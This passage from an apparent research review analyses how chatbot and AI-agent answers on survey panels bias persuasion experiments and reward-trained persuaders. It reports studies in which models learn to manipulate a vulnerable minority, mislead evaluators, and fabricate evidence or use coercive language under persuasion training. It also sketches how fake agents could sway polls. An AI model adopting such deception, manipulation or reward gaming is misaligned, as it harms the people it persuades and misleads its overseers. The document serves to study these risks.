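Long replies with links did better with both people and models. The two differed most clearly on novelty, which the researchers measured by how few words a reply shared with the original post. Novel replies were more likely to change people's views, whereas models were more often persuaded by replies that reused the post's words. Confident wording helped with people but had no detectable effect on models. Replies that used "we" and "our" did worse only with models.

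Chen and colleagues also describe models as more responsive to formatting than people, but their results hardly support this, since the two odds ratios are almost identical. The effect was statistically significant for models and narrowly missed significance for people, probably because the analysis of models pooled the judgments of all eight and so could detect smaller effects.

The researchers also sorted replies by whether they appealed to logic, emotion or credibility. Purely emotional replies persuaded people 41.7% of the time and models 24.3% of the time, but only about 60 replies (1% of the total) were of this kind, so the 41.7% could easily be off by more than 10 points. Appeals to credibility worked better on models than on people. Replies that combined all three appeals persuaded people 57.1% of the time and models 65.9% of the time. This result is more reliable because about 15%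 of replies combined all three.

Studies of only one audience fill in parts of the picture:

- For the GPT and Mistral models in *Persuasion Propagation*, endorsements from authorities and evidence produced the most lasting change, and appeals to logic or urgency produced less. This fits the weight that Chen and colleagues' models gave to credibility.
- In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), the model-written messages that persuaded people better than human ones were longer, more complex and more confident. Emotional content had no significant effect on people. That sits awkwardly with the idea that emotion is what people respond to and models miss.
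- *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) recorded conversations between people and models. People changed their stance after 83% of the model's messages that pointed them to real organisations or sources, and after 50% of those that appealed to logic. Because the researchers didn't assign these strategies at random, the model may have mentioned sources at moments when people were already wavering.

Changes in people's own views are a better measure of how persuasive a message is than their opinions about it. Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, showed crowdworkers pairs of replies to ChangeMyView posts. In 83% of cases, the workers judged a model's reply more likely to change the poster's view than a human reply that had actually changed it. Nearly all the models' replies contained expressions of trust, such as the phrase in the paper's title, which were rare in the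 successful human replies. Dönmez and Falenska also cite an experiment by Breum and colleagues in which people and AI agents both gave their highest ratings to messages that combined facts with trust, support and signs of respect. This agreement may show only that people and AI agents share an idea of what a persuasive message sounds like.

When people and models respond to the same features of a message, contamination changes the message's score but not necessarily its rank. Suppose message A moves people by 6 points and message B moves them by 5. If the messages move models by 12 and 10 points, A scores higher regardless of how many answers come from models. If they move models by 8 and 20 points, B overtakes A once enough of the answers come from models. Based on Chen and colleagues' evidence, this reversal could happen when A makes an unfamiliar argument and B restates the participant's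 own terms at length and cites an authority.

How often this would happen depends on which messages a study compares. Ashokkumar and colleagues' high correlation covers experiments on many subjects, with treatments of very different strength. They found a lower correlation with real effects in 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that test many interventions against each other. Megastudies are closer to the task of choosing the best of several persuasive messages. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) similarly argues that even when simulations are used only to rank interventions, the ranking is coarser than it looks, and only comparisons with human data can show by how much.

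No experiment has yet given people and models the same sequence of persuasive messages in a long conversation and compared their ratings with those of a control group. This is the test that matters most for conversational persuasion, but it would be hard to set up because a persuader adapts to each reply, so the two conversations would soon diverge. Chen and colleagues studied single replies and yes-or-no verdicts. In a further analysis, they asked models for a belief-change score from 0 to 100 and found similar results, but they had no such scores from people. Li and Ji used random assignment and numerical ratings, but had too few messages to show which features mattered.

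### A persona or "a good answer"

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models playing a role that researchers assigned. It therefore applies reasonably well to an AI agent respondent whose owner has told it to answer as a particular person, but poorly to a worker who pastes a question into ChatGPT and asks for a good answer.

| Experiment | What the researchers gave the model |
|---|---|
| Westwood | An invented person's demographics and instructions to answer like a human |
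| Ashokkumar and colleagues | Instructions to simulate representative Americans |
| Hoq and Weninger | A real participant's political affiliation and, where available, other details |
| Li and Ji | A real participant's demographics, politics and view of the scientific consensus |
| Chen and colleagues | A Reddit post to adopt as its own view, with no demographics |
| Bose | No persona, or one sentence describing an agreeable or disagreeable person |

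None of these experiments reproduced the worker's request. Bose's trials without a persona came closest, but they presented the model as a participant in a task rather than as an assistant to someone else.

The role a model is given affects how it responds. When Chen and colleagues asked their eight models to judge each reply as an outside observer instead of as the person who wrote the post, all eight became more resistant to persuasion. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 24% of the replies that had persuaded people, down from 84%, and 17% of the others, down from 75%. They attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with whoever is addressing them, because a model in the poster's role faces the argument directly. In Bose's experiment, one sentence describing the respondent as warm and cooperative raised Llama 3.3 70B's conformity from almost zero to 46.2% when the prompt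 also named the Asch study. That sentence mentioned valuing group harmony, so it came close to telling the model to conform.

A worker's request could raise or lower M. A worker who pastes the whole page may get a reply that praises the argument and recommends a high rating, because the message is the only view in the prompt. Asking for the answer that researchers want would make the chatbot even more likely to respond to the study's purpose. But a chatbot may instead suggest the middle of the scale, or explain both sides and let the worker choose the number. Any information it has stored about the worker would act as a kind of persona that the researcher can't see.

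The spread of the answers would probably differ too. Westwood's 300 personas gave varied ratings because their politics and backgrounds varied, but twenty workers who paste the same question into the same chatbot without describing themselves may get nearly the same number. Even a detailed profile doesn't show what a particular worker would have said. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used a statistical model to predict real employees' answers from their profiles, the predictions were only 1.0% better than those based on how often other respondents gave each answer.

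For AI agents with a persona, the evidence suggests that M usually has the same sign as H and is often larger. GPT-5.2's response to credibility labels is a counterexample. Nobody has measured M for chatbot-assisted ratings, which appear from the chat logs to be the more common problem on Prolific.

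## How far contamination shifts a measured effect

Some simple arithmetic shows how much each possible value of M would matter.

### The mixture formula

Suppose machines supply a share *p* of the answers in both the treatment group and the control group. In the control group, people give an average rating of *a* and machines give an average of *b*. The message raises people's average by H and the machines' average by M. The averages for the two groups are then:

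treatment group = (1 − *p*)(*a* + H) + *p*(*b* + M)

control group = (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*

Subtracting the second from the first removes *a* and *b*:

measured effect = (1 − *p*)H + *p*M

The researcher wants to know H, so the bias is the measured effect minus H:

bias = *p*(M − H)

Machine answers therefore shrink the measured effect when M is below H and inflate it when M is above H. If M and H are equal, even heavy contamination leaves the estimate unchanged on average.

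The table takes one pair of values from Westwood's experiment on support for a military strike, where H was 9 points and M was 34. It also shows what would happen if the treatment had no effect on the machines' answers.

| Share of machine answers | Source of the share | Measured effect if M = 34 | Measured effect if M = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Chat logs on Prolific | 9.25 | 8.9 |
| 4.4% | Westwood and Frederick's projection | 10.1 | 8.6 |
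| 10% | Asher and colleagues' simulation | 11.5 | 8.1 |
| 16% | Flagged on MTurk, Gordon and colleagues | 13 | 7.6 |
| 41% | Flagged on MTurk, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | 19.25 | 5.3 |

In the last two rows of the M = 34 column, every flagged respondent is counted as an AI agent, which the evidence does not support. Retraction Watch and Zhang, Walatka and colleagues describe these respondents only as possible AI. If most were scripted bots or careless people, the M = 0 column would be closer to the truth, and the contamination would shrink the measured effect instead of inflating it.

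At 1% contamination, the bias is a quarter of a point. The human version of the strike experiment had a margin of error of about 3 points, so nobody would notice. A larger sample narrows the margin of error but does not reduce the bias, so contamination is a bigger problem for very large studies of small effects.

Westwood warns that agents could cause false positives to proliferate, with studies finding effects where people show none. How serious this is depends heavily on *p*. Suppose a message does nothing to people and moves agents by 34 points. With 1% contamination, the measured effect is 0.34 points. If the outcome is a yes-or-no question on which opinion is evenly split, a study would need about 166,000 people in each group to find that effect statistically significant half the time. With 10% contamination, the measured effect is 3.4 points and the study would need only about 1,700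 people per group, a size many survey experiments reach.

The formula can also show whether contamination alone could produce a result. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, language models moved opinion 8.2 points more than ordinary Prolific workers. If 1% of the ratings came from machines, those ratings would have to differ by 820 points between the two kinds of persuader to produce the whole gap, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. At 10%, they would have to differ by 82 points. Equal contamination in the groups is a very poor explanation for the gap, though it could still have changed its size a little.

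M can differ between the routes to a machine answer, so a more general version of the calculation gives each route its own share and its own M, then adds the biases. Suppose 1% of answers come from agents with an M of 34, and another 3% come from workers who pasted only the rating item into a chatbot, so that M is zero. If H is 9, the agents add 0.25 points and the pasted items subtract 0.27, leaving a bias of only −0.02 points even though 4% of answers come from machines. The bias would be larger if the study had only the 1% of answers from agents. A platform's overall contamination rate is therefore a poor guide to the bias unless researchers also know what kinds of machine answers it includes.

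### Two published simulations

Sehgal and colleagues cite two simulations that point in opposite directions. In the first, by Asher and colleagues, an effect of 0.40 standard deviations falls to 0.36 when 10% of participants use AI. This is what the formula predicts if M is zero, since 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.36.

That assumption fits pasted rating items and random clicking better than it fits agents that read the message, so the simulation is better evidence about dilution than about AI assistance in general.

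The second simulation, by Westwood and Frederick, projects that 4.4% assistance would inflate a result by 2.3 percentage points. If that result is a treatment effect, the formula implies that M exceeds H by 2.3 / 0.044, or about 52 points. That is about twice the 25-point gap in Westwood's strike experiment, which would inflate the effect by only 1.1 points at the same rate of assistance. If H were 9, M would have to be about 61, so the treatment would have to change an agent's answer in most cases.

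Weaker assumptions can give the same number. If 48% of people support something and every machine answer supports it, replacing 4.4% of the people with machines raises measured support by 0.044 × 52, or 2.3 points. But this would bias the level of support, not the difference between two groups. Sehgal and colleagues do not specify which outcome or assumptions produced the 2.3 points, and the gaps that Rothschild and colleagues criticised in the original letter make the figure hard to check. It is therefore weak evidence about persuasion experiments.

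Sehgal and colleagues also point out that both simulations assume more than four times the contamination they observed. The bias is proportional to *p*, so at 1% contamination the effect in the first simulation would fall from 0.40 to 0.396, and the inflation in the second would be about half a point.

### Shifting an average without shifting an effect

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues report that presumed AI responses changed the results of their survey on seven platforms. At the end, they asked participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. Respondents who failed the detection tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. The average was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among people tested in person. After the researchers removed the flagged respondents, the MTurk average fell to 1.22 and no longer differed significantly from the in-person average.

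This shows that flagged respondents can substantially change an average, but it is weaker evidence that machine-generated answers caused the change. People who use chatbots on surveys presumably find the practice more acceptable than people who don't, so the flagged group could have given higher ratings even if every rating was sincere. Users and non-users are also especially likely to disagree on this question, and the gap might be much smaller for a question about taxes.

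More importantly for persuasion research, the survey compared average ratings and did not measure a treatment effect. In the mixture formula, *b* can be far from *a* without affecting the measured effect, because the same difference is in both groups and cancels in the subtraction.

The same distinction applies to Westwood's calculation about election polls. He used seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, with an average of 1,599 respondents. He calculated that it would take between 10 and 52 fake respondents programmed to favour one candidate to change which candidate was ahead, and between 55 and 97 to move the new leader beyond the poll's margin of error.

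These numbers are small because the polls were close. A one-point lead among 1,599 people is 16 answers, so 17 extra answers for the trailing candidate reverse it. In a poll of average size, 10 to 52 fake answers would make up about 0.6% to 3.1% of the sample, which is within the range researchers have found for various kinds of machine answers on Prolific.

But the figure of 10 to 52 fake respondents assumes a deliberate attack in which they all favour the same candidate. A worker who uses an agent to earn money has no reason to arrange this. Without partisan instructions, Westwood's agent chose the Democratic candidate in a 2028 presidential race 56.3% of the time and the Republican 38.3% of the time. Each uninstructed agent therefore moved the margin towards the Democrat by an average of 0.18 votes. Reversing a Republican lead would take more than five times as many of these agents, and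 they would widen a Democratic lead.

Now suppose that someone adds 52 such respondents, who could reverse the result of a poll, to a randomized experiment with 1,599 people. Each fake respondent gives a policy the highest possible rating, whatever the message says. Random assignment puts about 26 of them in each group. Chance will rarely divide them exactly evenly, but the usual standard error allows for that. Both averages rise by a similar amount, so the bias in the level cancels. The fake respondents still dilute the measured effect, because they do not react to the message. If H is 9, the measured effect falls to 8.7, a reduction of about 3%.

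To inflate the effect, an attacker would need agents whose answers depend on their experimental group. An agent could do this without knowing how the experiment works if its owner told it to agree with any message it was shown. Westwood didn't test that instruction, but his pro-Republican instruction raised the Republican share on the 2028 question from 38.3% to 97.3%, so the model followed simple directions of this kind. If M were 60, 52 agents would raise an effect of 9 points by about 1.6 points.

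### When contamination differs between groups

The cancellation depends on *p* being the same in both groups. Let *p*ₜ be the share of machine answers in the treatment group and *p*꜀ the share in the control group. Subtracting the averages now leaves an extra term:

measured effect = (1 − *p*ₜ)H + *p*ₜM + (*p*ₜ − *p*꜀)(*b* − *a*)

The extra term is the difference in contamination multiplied by the difference between machines' and people's ratings without the message. It can produce a measured effect even when the message changes neither people's nor machines' ratings.

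Suppose people rate a policy at 40 and chatbots rate it at 70. The treatment group reads a long, dull article and the control group reads nothing, and chatbots supply 5% of the treatment group's ratings but only 1% of the control group's. The extra term is then 0.04 × 30, or 1.2 points, even if H and M are both zero. In the 2026 debate study, ordinary workers moved opinion by 4.7 points, so an error of 1.2 would matter. If chatbots rated the policy at 10 instead of 70, the error would be −1.2. Unequal contamination of this kind therefore inflates the measured effect of messages that argue for what chatbots already tend to say.

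Sehgal and colleagues found higher odds of assistance in longer submissions, which makes a difference of this kind plausible, although they compared whole studies rather than groups within one experiment. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* provides experimental evidence that small changes to a task can alter the rate. AI use on its summarising task was around 30%, and it fell by about half when researchers asked workers not to use AI and made pasting difficult. If only one group in an experiment faced such obstacles, and contamination differed between groups by 15 percentage points as a result, the ratings above would give an error of 4.5 points. Chatbots probably supply attitude ratings far less often than summaries, so 4.5 points is an extreme case, but even a small fraction of that could matter.

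Giving the control group a similar task helps. In the 2026 debate study, for example, the neutral chat required a similar amount of typing and also blocked pasting. But contamination could still be higher in the control group if people found small talk with a chatbot duller than a political argument, and the extra term would then change sign.

Researchers can introduce the same problem when they remove machine answers. Suppose 5% of answers in both groups come from machines, but only the treatment group has to write a comment about the message. Screening the comments with a detector for AI-written text removes four-fifths of the machine answers in the treatment group and none in the control group. Machines then make up about 1% of the treatment group and 5% of the control group. With the ratings above, the extra term goes from zero before the exclusions to about −1.2 points after them.

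If the detector also excludes honest people who write in an unusual style, it removes them from only one group. The two groups may then differ in ways that random assignment had balanced, and the formula does not include that error.

Dropout rates can also differ between groups. If a tedious treatment makes a fifth of the human participants leave but every machine finishes, contamination in that group rises from 5% to 6.2%. If human and machine ratings differ by 30 points, the error is about 0.35 points. This small error adds to any bias from losing less patient people.

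### Lost precision

Even when contamination barely changes the average effect, it can make the effect harder to detect. The number of participants a study needs is proportional to the variance of the outcome divided by the square of the effect. If 10% of answers come from machines and M is zero, the measured effect falls to 0.9 of its true size, and the study needs about 1.23 times as many participants (1 / 0.9²).

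Asher and colleagues estimate that the level of cheating they found, about 9%, can reduce measured effects by 10% and increase required sample sizes by up to 30%. The smaller effect alone would increase the required sample size by about 23%. A rise of roughly 5% in variance would explain the rest. Assisted and unassisted participants' average scores would have to differ by about 0.8 standard deviations to produce that rise. The flagged participants outscored the others by more than that on at least one measure, so the estimate is plausible for tests of ability. Attitude ratings have no correct answers, so the difference in averages could be smaller or larger.

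Pre-post designs can lose much more precision. Suppose people's first and final ratings correlate at 0.8, but 10% of participants give the first rating themselves and take the final one from a chatbot. If the chatbot's ratings have the same average and spread as people's but are unrelated to the participant's first rating, the correlation falls to 0.72. Adjusting for the first rating then leaves 48% of the variance in final ratings unexplained, instead of 36%. If M is also zero, the study needs about 65% more participants to detect the same human effect, or about 6% more at 1% contamination.

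An agent that gives both ratings might not cause this loss. If it retains its first answer and stays close to it, the two ratings could correlate at least as strongly as people's do.

Machine answers can also make a study look more precise than it should. *Prevalence and Prevention* found that text written with chatbots was high in quality but homogeneous, and ratings might be too if many workers asked the same chatbot the same question. In the simplest case, where 10% of participants submit a number equal to the human average, the variance falls by 10% and the confidence interval narrows by about 5%, although the study contains fewer human answers. If M is zero, the measured effect is also 10% too small. Researchers who look only for noisy data would miss this contamination.

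### The same workers in many studies

The formula treats each study separately, but the same people take part in many studies on a panel. A few heavy users produce most assisted submissions, so a study that happens to attract them could have much more contamination than the platform average, while another might have almost none.

The same worker may contribute several conversations to a study. If someone relays ten conversations through a chatbot, the dataset contains ten related errors. An analysis that treats the conversations as independent will underestimate the uncertainty. Grouping the observations by worker when calculating standard errors fixes that, but it doesn't remove the bias in the measured effect.

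Combining studies doesn't remove the bias either. Lin describes the distortions from AI as systematic and "model-shaped", and studies whose participants consult the same chatbot are likely to share them. If ten experiments each have a margin of error of 3 points, their average has a margin of just under 1 point. With H at 9, M at 34 and 4.4% contamination in every study, the shared bias is 1.1 points, which is larger than the average's margin of error. With 1% contamination, the bias is 0.25 points, and it would take about 144 such studies to reduce the margin to that size.

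Westwood found a similar weakness in polling averages. He simulated an attack on five of ten polls, each with 1,500 respondents. Fewer than 30 biased answers in each of the five were enough to make a narrow lead in the average look like a statistical tie. Experiments are better protected against this attack because a constant bias cancels when the treatment and control groups are compared. A difference between M and H that is shared across studies does not cancel, so a replication on the same panel could recruit some of the same workers, receive answers from the same chatbot and reproduce the original error.

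## What a persuasion system rewarded through a panel would learn

When machines supply 1% of the ratings, they barely change the result of a single experiment. But a persuasion optimizer compares many messages on their scores alone and keeps the highest-scoring, so even an error that small could decide which of two similar messages it selects.

### Systems already chosen by panel ratings

Hackenburg and colleagues tested a reward-trained persuader in their 2025 study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, recruited through Prolific between December 2024 and May 2025. They trained the reward model on conversations from the first experiment, then used it to select each reply from 12 candidates in the second and 20 in the third.

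With two open Llama models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points. The smaller model went from about 6 points to about 9, matching or exceeding a much larger GPT-4o model from August 2024. With commercial models such as GPT-4.5, the gain averaged only 0.63 points, and it appeared in the third experiment (0.80) but not in the second (−0.08). The researchers suggest that these models' candidate replies may have been too similar for the reward model's selection to make much difference. Their other method, fine-tuning on the most persuasive conversations, added a statistically insignificant 0.26 points.

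The paper's main text mentions no check for AI respondents. The only screening it describes is a short pre-experiment writing task, which a chatbot could pass. The participants who tested the reward model also came from Prolific, so if machine answers affected the training data, similar answers probably affected the test.

The earlier calculation for the 2026 debate study also gives an upper limit on how much of this gain machine answers could explain. If people's ratings did not rise, machine ratings would have to rise by the measured gain divided by *p* to account for the whole gain.

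| Measured gain | Points | Extra shift needed among machines at 1% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, open Llama models | 2.32 | 232 | 23 |
| Best prompt over the next best | 0.92 | 92 | 9 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 | 63 | 6 |

At 1% contamination, machines would have to shift by 232 points to produce the whole Llama gain. That is impossible on a 100-point scale, so people must account for most of it. The gain for commercial models is less secure, because at 10% contamination machines would only have to respond 6 points more to the chosen replies than to ordinary ones to produce it.

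The middle row comes from a comparison of eight prompts in the same study. A prompt that told the model to supply facts and evidence beat a basic instruction to be persuasive by 2.29 points, and the runner-up beat the basic instruction by 1.37. When Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI against expert persuaders in 2026, they trained no reward model, but they gave the AI the prompt strategy that had won in 2025. In effect, they used one panel's ratings to choose the persuader for the next panel, doing by hand what an optimizer does automatically.

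They screened participants more closely in 2026, excluding anyone who failed an engagement test scored by GPT-4. They also measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

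Machine answers seem less likely to explain this result than to explain a change in ratings. A worker loses nothing by letting a chatbot set a slider, but £1 is five minutes' pay at the study's rate, so most workers would probably decide for themselves whether to donate it. An unattended agent might still donate its owner's money.

In September 2026, the researchers asked participants in the attitude experiments to rate the same policies again. Among the 2,782 who did, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers argue that inattention or a wish to please can hardly explain an effect that lasts for months. Most machine answers can hardly explain it either, because a chatbot asked for a rating months later would not normally have the old conversation in its prompt. But this argument supports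 only the 1.9 points that remained. The rest may have been lost to ordinary forgetting. The 2025 study also found effects after a month, but it followed up only participants from its first experiment, which took place before the reward model existed.

Much of the other evidence on AI persuasion also comes from panels. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) found seven studies that met their criteria and compared language models directly with human persuaders. All seven recruited participants through the panel suppliers Prolific, MTurk or Lucid. A developer looking for data on what persuades people would therefore find mostly panel ratings.

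### When the worse message wins

An optimizer has no separate access to the effects on people and on machines. It receives one score per message, which by the mixture formula is (1 − *p*)H + *p*M. Suppose message A works better on people and message B works better on machines. B gets the higher score when

*p* × (B's advantage among machines) > (1 − *p*) × (B's deficit among people)

Dividing both sides gives the ranking condition:

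advantage among machines / deficit among people > (1 − *p*) / *p*

For B to win, its advantage among machines must be more than 99 times its deficit among people at 1% contamination, and more than 9 times at 10%. The table shows how much worse B can do among people and still win.

| Share of machine answers | Ratio B must exceed | Largest deficit if B's advantage is 10 points | If it is 60 points |
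|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 199 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| 1% | 99 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 9 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| 41% | 1.4 | 6.9 | 42 |

In an earlier example, A moved people by 6 points and models by 8, while B moved people by 5 and models by 20. B trails A by 1 point among people but leads by 12 among models, so it scores higher overall once models supply more than one answer in 13, or about 7.7%.

The condition also limits the total damage. On a 100-point scale, machines' average ratings of two messages can differ by at most 100 points. So at 1% contamination, the top-scoring message can be at most about 1 point less persuasive to people than the best one available, however many messages the optimizer tries. At 10%, the limit is about 11 points. One point is small compared with the AI's 12.9-point effect in the 2026 study, but it is more than the reward model added to the commercial models' effect.

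This limit depends on the scores being accurate averages and on *p* being the same for every message. An optimizer could find messages that raise *p*. If long, dense messages lead more workers to consult a chatbot, and chatbots tend to rate the policy highly anyway, those messages score better without persuading anyone. The unequal contamination in the earlier example of a dull article would add 1.2 points to a message's score. Length is a realistic concern because the AI's replies in the 2026 study averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the elite debaters'.

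Some features of a message make no difference to people. If B differs from its alternative only in such a feature, it has no deficit among people, so any advantage among machines gives it the higher score, even at a very low *p*. Contamination would therefore probably affect these features before it made a system noticeably less persuasive.

### Fixed messages and conversations

An advertisement or a leaflet is the same for everyone, so its author must accept the trade-off between people and machines. A conversational system can avoid the trade-off because its later messages can depend on the respondent's replies. It can send B to respondents whose replies look machine-written and A to everyone else. Compared with sending A to everyone, this raises the score by *p* times B's advantage among machines, without reducing the effect on people.

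The system can do this without a concept of a chatbot. When certain continuations score well after certain kinds of reply during training, reinforcement makes the system more likely to produce those continuations after those kinds of reply.

In practice the cue will be imperfect. Let *d* be the share of machine respondents who show it and *f* the share of people who do. Sending B to everyone who shows the cue raises the score when

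advantage among machines / deficit among people > ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (*f* / *d*)

If half of the machines and one person in a hundred show the cue, the required ratio at 1% contamination falls from 99 to about 2. At 10%, it falls from 9 to less than 0.2. The people harmed would be those who happen to write like a chatbot, perhaps because they write formally or have translated their replies, since they would receive arguments selected for their effect on machines.

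Most ways workers use chatbots would not provide this cue. A worker who takes only the final rating from ChatGPT still writes the replies themselves. If the worker pastes in the transcript, the persuader's words can affect the rating, but the system cannot detect whether a person or a chatbot will give it, so the same trade-off applies as with a leaflet. Only an AI agent or a relayed conversation produces machine-written replies, and unattended agents appear to be rare on Prolific.

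For about half of the conversations that trained its personalised version, the 2025 reward model also received the participant's first rating, background details and the reasons they had written before the conversation. If a chatbot had written those reasons, their style could have been a cue from the first turn. However, the forms of personalisation that Hackenburg and colleagues tried added 0.43 points on average, and none added more than 1 point, so this kind of tailoring, including any accidental tailoring to machines, contributed little to the scores in that study. A system could still have picked up cues from the conversation itself.

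### Learning to single out a few users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that a language model can learn to treat a small minority of users differently. They simulated users who gave a thumbs up or thumbs down, and trained small open models repeatedly on that feedback. In one setting, users seeking support told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful. A minority rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, while the rest rewarded sound advice.

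When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the trained model learned to encourage those users and still gave the others appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of fading when the minority was even smaller. In most of these trials, the users' background descriptions hinted at how gullible or independent they were, but the result held when the researchers removed any statement that the minority were gullible. The model trained with the 2% minority scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

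This fits the arithmetic for conversations. The model could distinguish the two groups, so it could cater to the minority without losing reward from the majority, and a share of 2% was enough. This is good evidence that rarity alone doesn't prevent targeting. But the researchers made the groups sharply different and gave the model a clear cue to tell them apart. On a survey panel, the cue would be writing style, and nobody has measured how strongly that predicts a machine's final rating. All the users were also simulated. For evidence from real people, the researchers cite a separate study by Wen and colleagues, which found that models trained on human feedback could learn to mislead the evaluators who judged their answers to factual and coding questions.

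Williams and colleagues also distinguish fixed messages from conversations, though in different terms. Paid evaluators usually judge text from a model that has no information about them, so the model can exploit only weaknesses they share on average. When evaluators talk to the model themselves, their messages give it that information. A persuasion study conducted by chat is the second case.

Two later papers extend parts of this result:

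- *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) trained persuaders against simulated listeners. Those that faced a mixture of listener types in training changed beliefs more, on new cases, than those that faced only ideal reasoners. Case studies suggested that they had learned to adapt how they presented evidence. The examples include anticipating counterarguments and handling weak evidence more carefully, which might simply help with every listener, so they are modest evidence of targeting.
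- *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that ordinary users who could only rate a model's outputs were able to make it adopt false claims for everyone, using a small volume of malicious feedback. Those users deliberately pushed in one direction. Workers who consult chatbots have no such plan, but chatbots tend to agree with one another more than with people, so their ratings could push in a common direction by accident.

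### Persuaders trained on machine audiences

No study appears to have shown a persuasion system learning to shift the answers of machine respondents in a human panel. In the closest experiments, the optimizer's audience consists entirely of language models, so *p* is 100%.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey. A small model played the prosecutor, and a larger one played a juror who reported a probability of conviction after each of three exchanges. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Against a juror who began at 10%, one prosecutor model raised the probability by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 after 100 training steps.

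The prosecutor was supposed to rely on a fixed list of evidence, but it invented about one claim per trial before training and more than six afterwards. After training, it also used more coercive language, such as "I urge you to update your belief". That phrase suits a respondent that reports its belief as a number on request, but would probably sound odd to a member of the public.

The researchers analyzed 8,800 conversations to see which tactics were associated with larger changes in belief. After adjusting for the case and the set-up, false information, misrepresentation and coercion had some of the strongest associations, though appeals to logic also had strong associations. These are correlations, but training did increase the use of the same dishonest tactics.

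In one condition of the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 percentage points, but its persuasive effect on people on Prolific did not change significantly. People also did not reliably notice inaccuracy. In the 2026 study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied.

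Fabrication may therefore be one of the features that people neither reward nor punish. If so, a small share of machine ratings could determine whether a system learns it. The tasks are too different to compare directly, since one is a mock trial with a language-model juror and the other is a policy debate with the public. The 2025 reward model lowered the Llama models' share of accurate claims by 2.22 points, but this could have happened without any machine ratings, as the researchers think inaccuracy was probably a by-product of making more claims.

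El and Zou (*Moloch's Bargain*, 2025) found a similar pattern when they trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more, even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. Again, the experiment can't show whether a human audience would have rewarded the same behaviour.

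*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a persuader's skill transferred to listening models not used in its training. After each exchange, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the listening model three yes-or-no questions, such as whether it was more open to the proposal than before. They rewarded the persuader for any rise in the listener's internal probability of answering "yes", then discarded the copy so that the questions never entered the real conversation. The trained persuader won full acceptance in 52.5% of test conversations, compared with 35.8% for the best version trained without this signal.

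This matters for a panel because workers use several chatbots. If each chatbot responded to different things, their influence on the reward would partly cancel out. Transfer between models suggests that they may respond more alike, so less of their influence would cancel out. However, the models persuaded in the test had been given detailed psychological profiles, and most workers give their chatbot no such profile.

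### How small a signal training can use

Suppose a feature of a message shifts machine ratings by 60 points and makes no difference to people. It adds 0.6 points to the average rating when machines supply 1% of the answers, and 6 points when they supply 10%. A researcher who wanted to detect that difference between two equal groups would need this many responses in each:

responses per group ≈ 15.7 × (standard deviation / difference)²

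The figure 15.7 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With a standard deviation of 25, detecting a difference of 6 points requires about 270 responses per group, an ordinary sample size, while detecting a difference of 0.6 points requires about 27,000. At 1% contamination, very few studies of a single message are large enough to detect even this extreme effect.

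An optimizer can draw on many messages at once, because a reward model learns from all its training conversations together. Features such as a confident tone or a cited authority recur in thousands of messages about unrelated subjects. If half of the 56,283 conversations used to train the 2025 reward model contained such a feature, about 28,000 would have it and about 28,000 would not, which is just enough. Taking people's first ratings into account could cut the number needed to roughly 10,000 in each group.

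An optimizer that keeps the higher-scoring message can also learn from differences that aren't statistically significant. With 2,700 responses per group, an experiment would have only about a 14% chance of finding the 0.6-point difference significant, but the message with the feature would still have the higher average, and be chosen, about 81% of the time. Over many such choices, a small bias in one direction can accumulate, while random errors tend to cancel.

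Pooling also strengthens the signal from human respondents. At 1% contamination, a feature that moves people by 1 point adds 0.99 points to the score, more than the 60-point effect on machines adds. An optimizer would therefore tend to learn first what works on people. The calculation also assumes that the feature appears at random. In real conversations, a persuader may cite an authority because the respondent seems doubtful, so the reward model may misestimate the effect of doing so on people as well as machines.

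### Reasons the effect may stay small

**Machine answers are rare.** Judging from the chat logs, ChatGPT supplied attitude ratings in at most about 0.5% of Prolific submissions. At that rate, the 60-point feature adds 0.3 points to the score, and 56,283 conversations would include fewer than 300 machine ratings. Some of those would come from workers who never showed the chatbot the persuader's messages, so they would carry no information about what changes machine ratings.

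Selecting conversations for training can raise the share that is contaminated, though. Developers who train only on the most persuasive conversations select for large changes in rating, and a change may be large because a person gave the first rating and a chatbot gave the second. Suppose 16% of human-rated conversations and 50% of machine-rated ones pass the cutoff. Selection would then raise contamination from 1% to 3%, or from 10% to 26%. In the 2025 study, training on selected conversations produced no significant gain in persuasion, so there is no sign that such contamination had much effect in practice.

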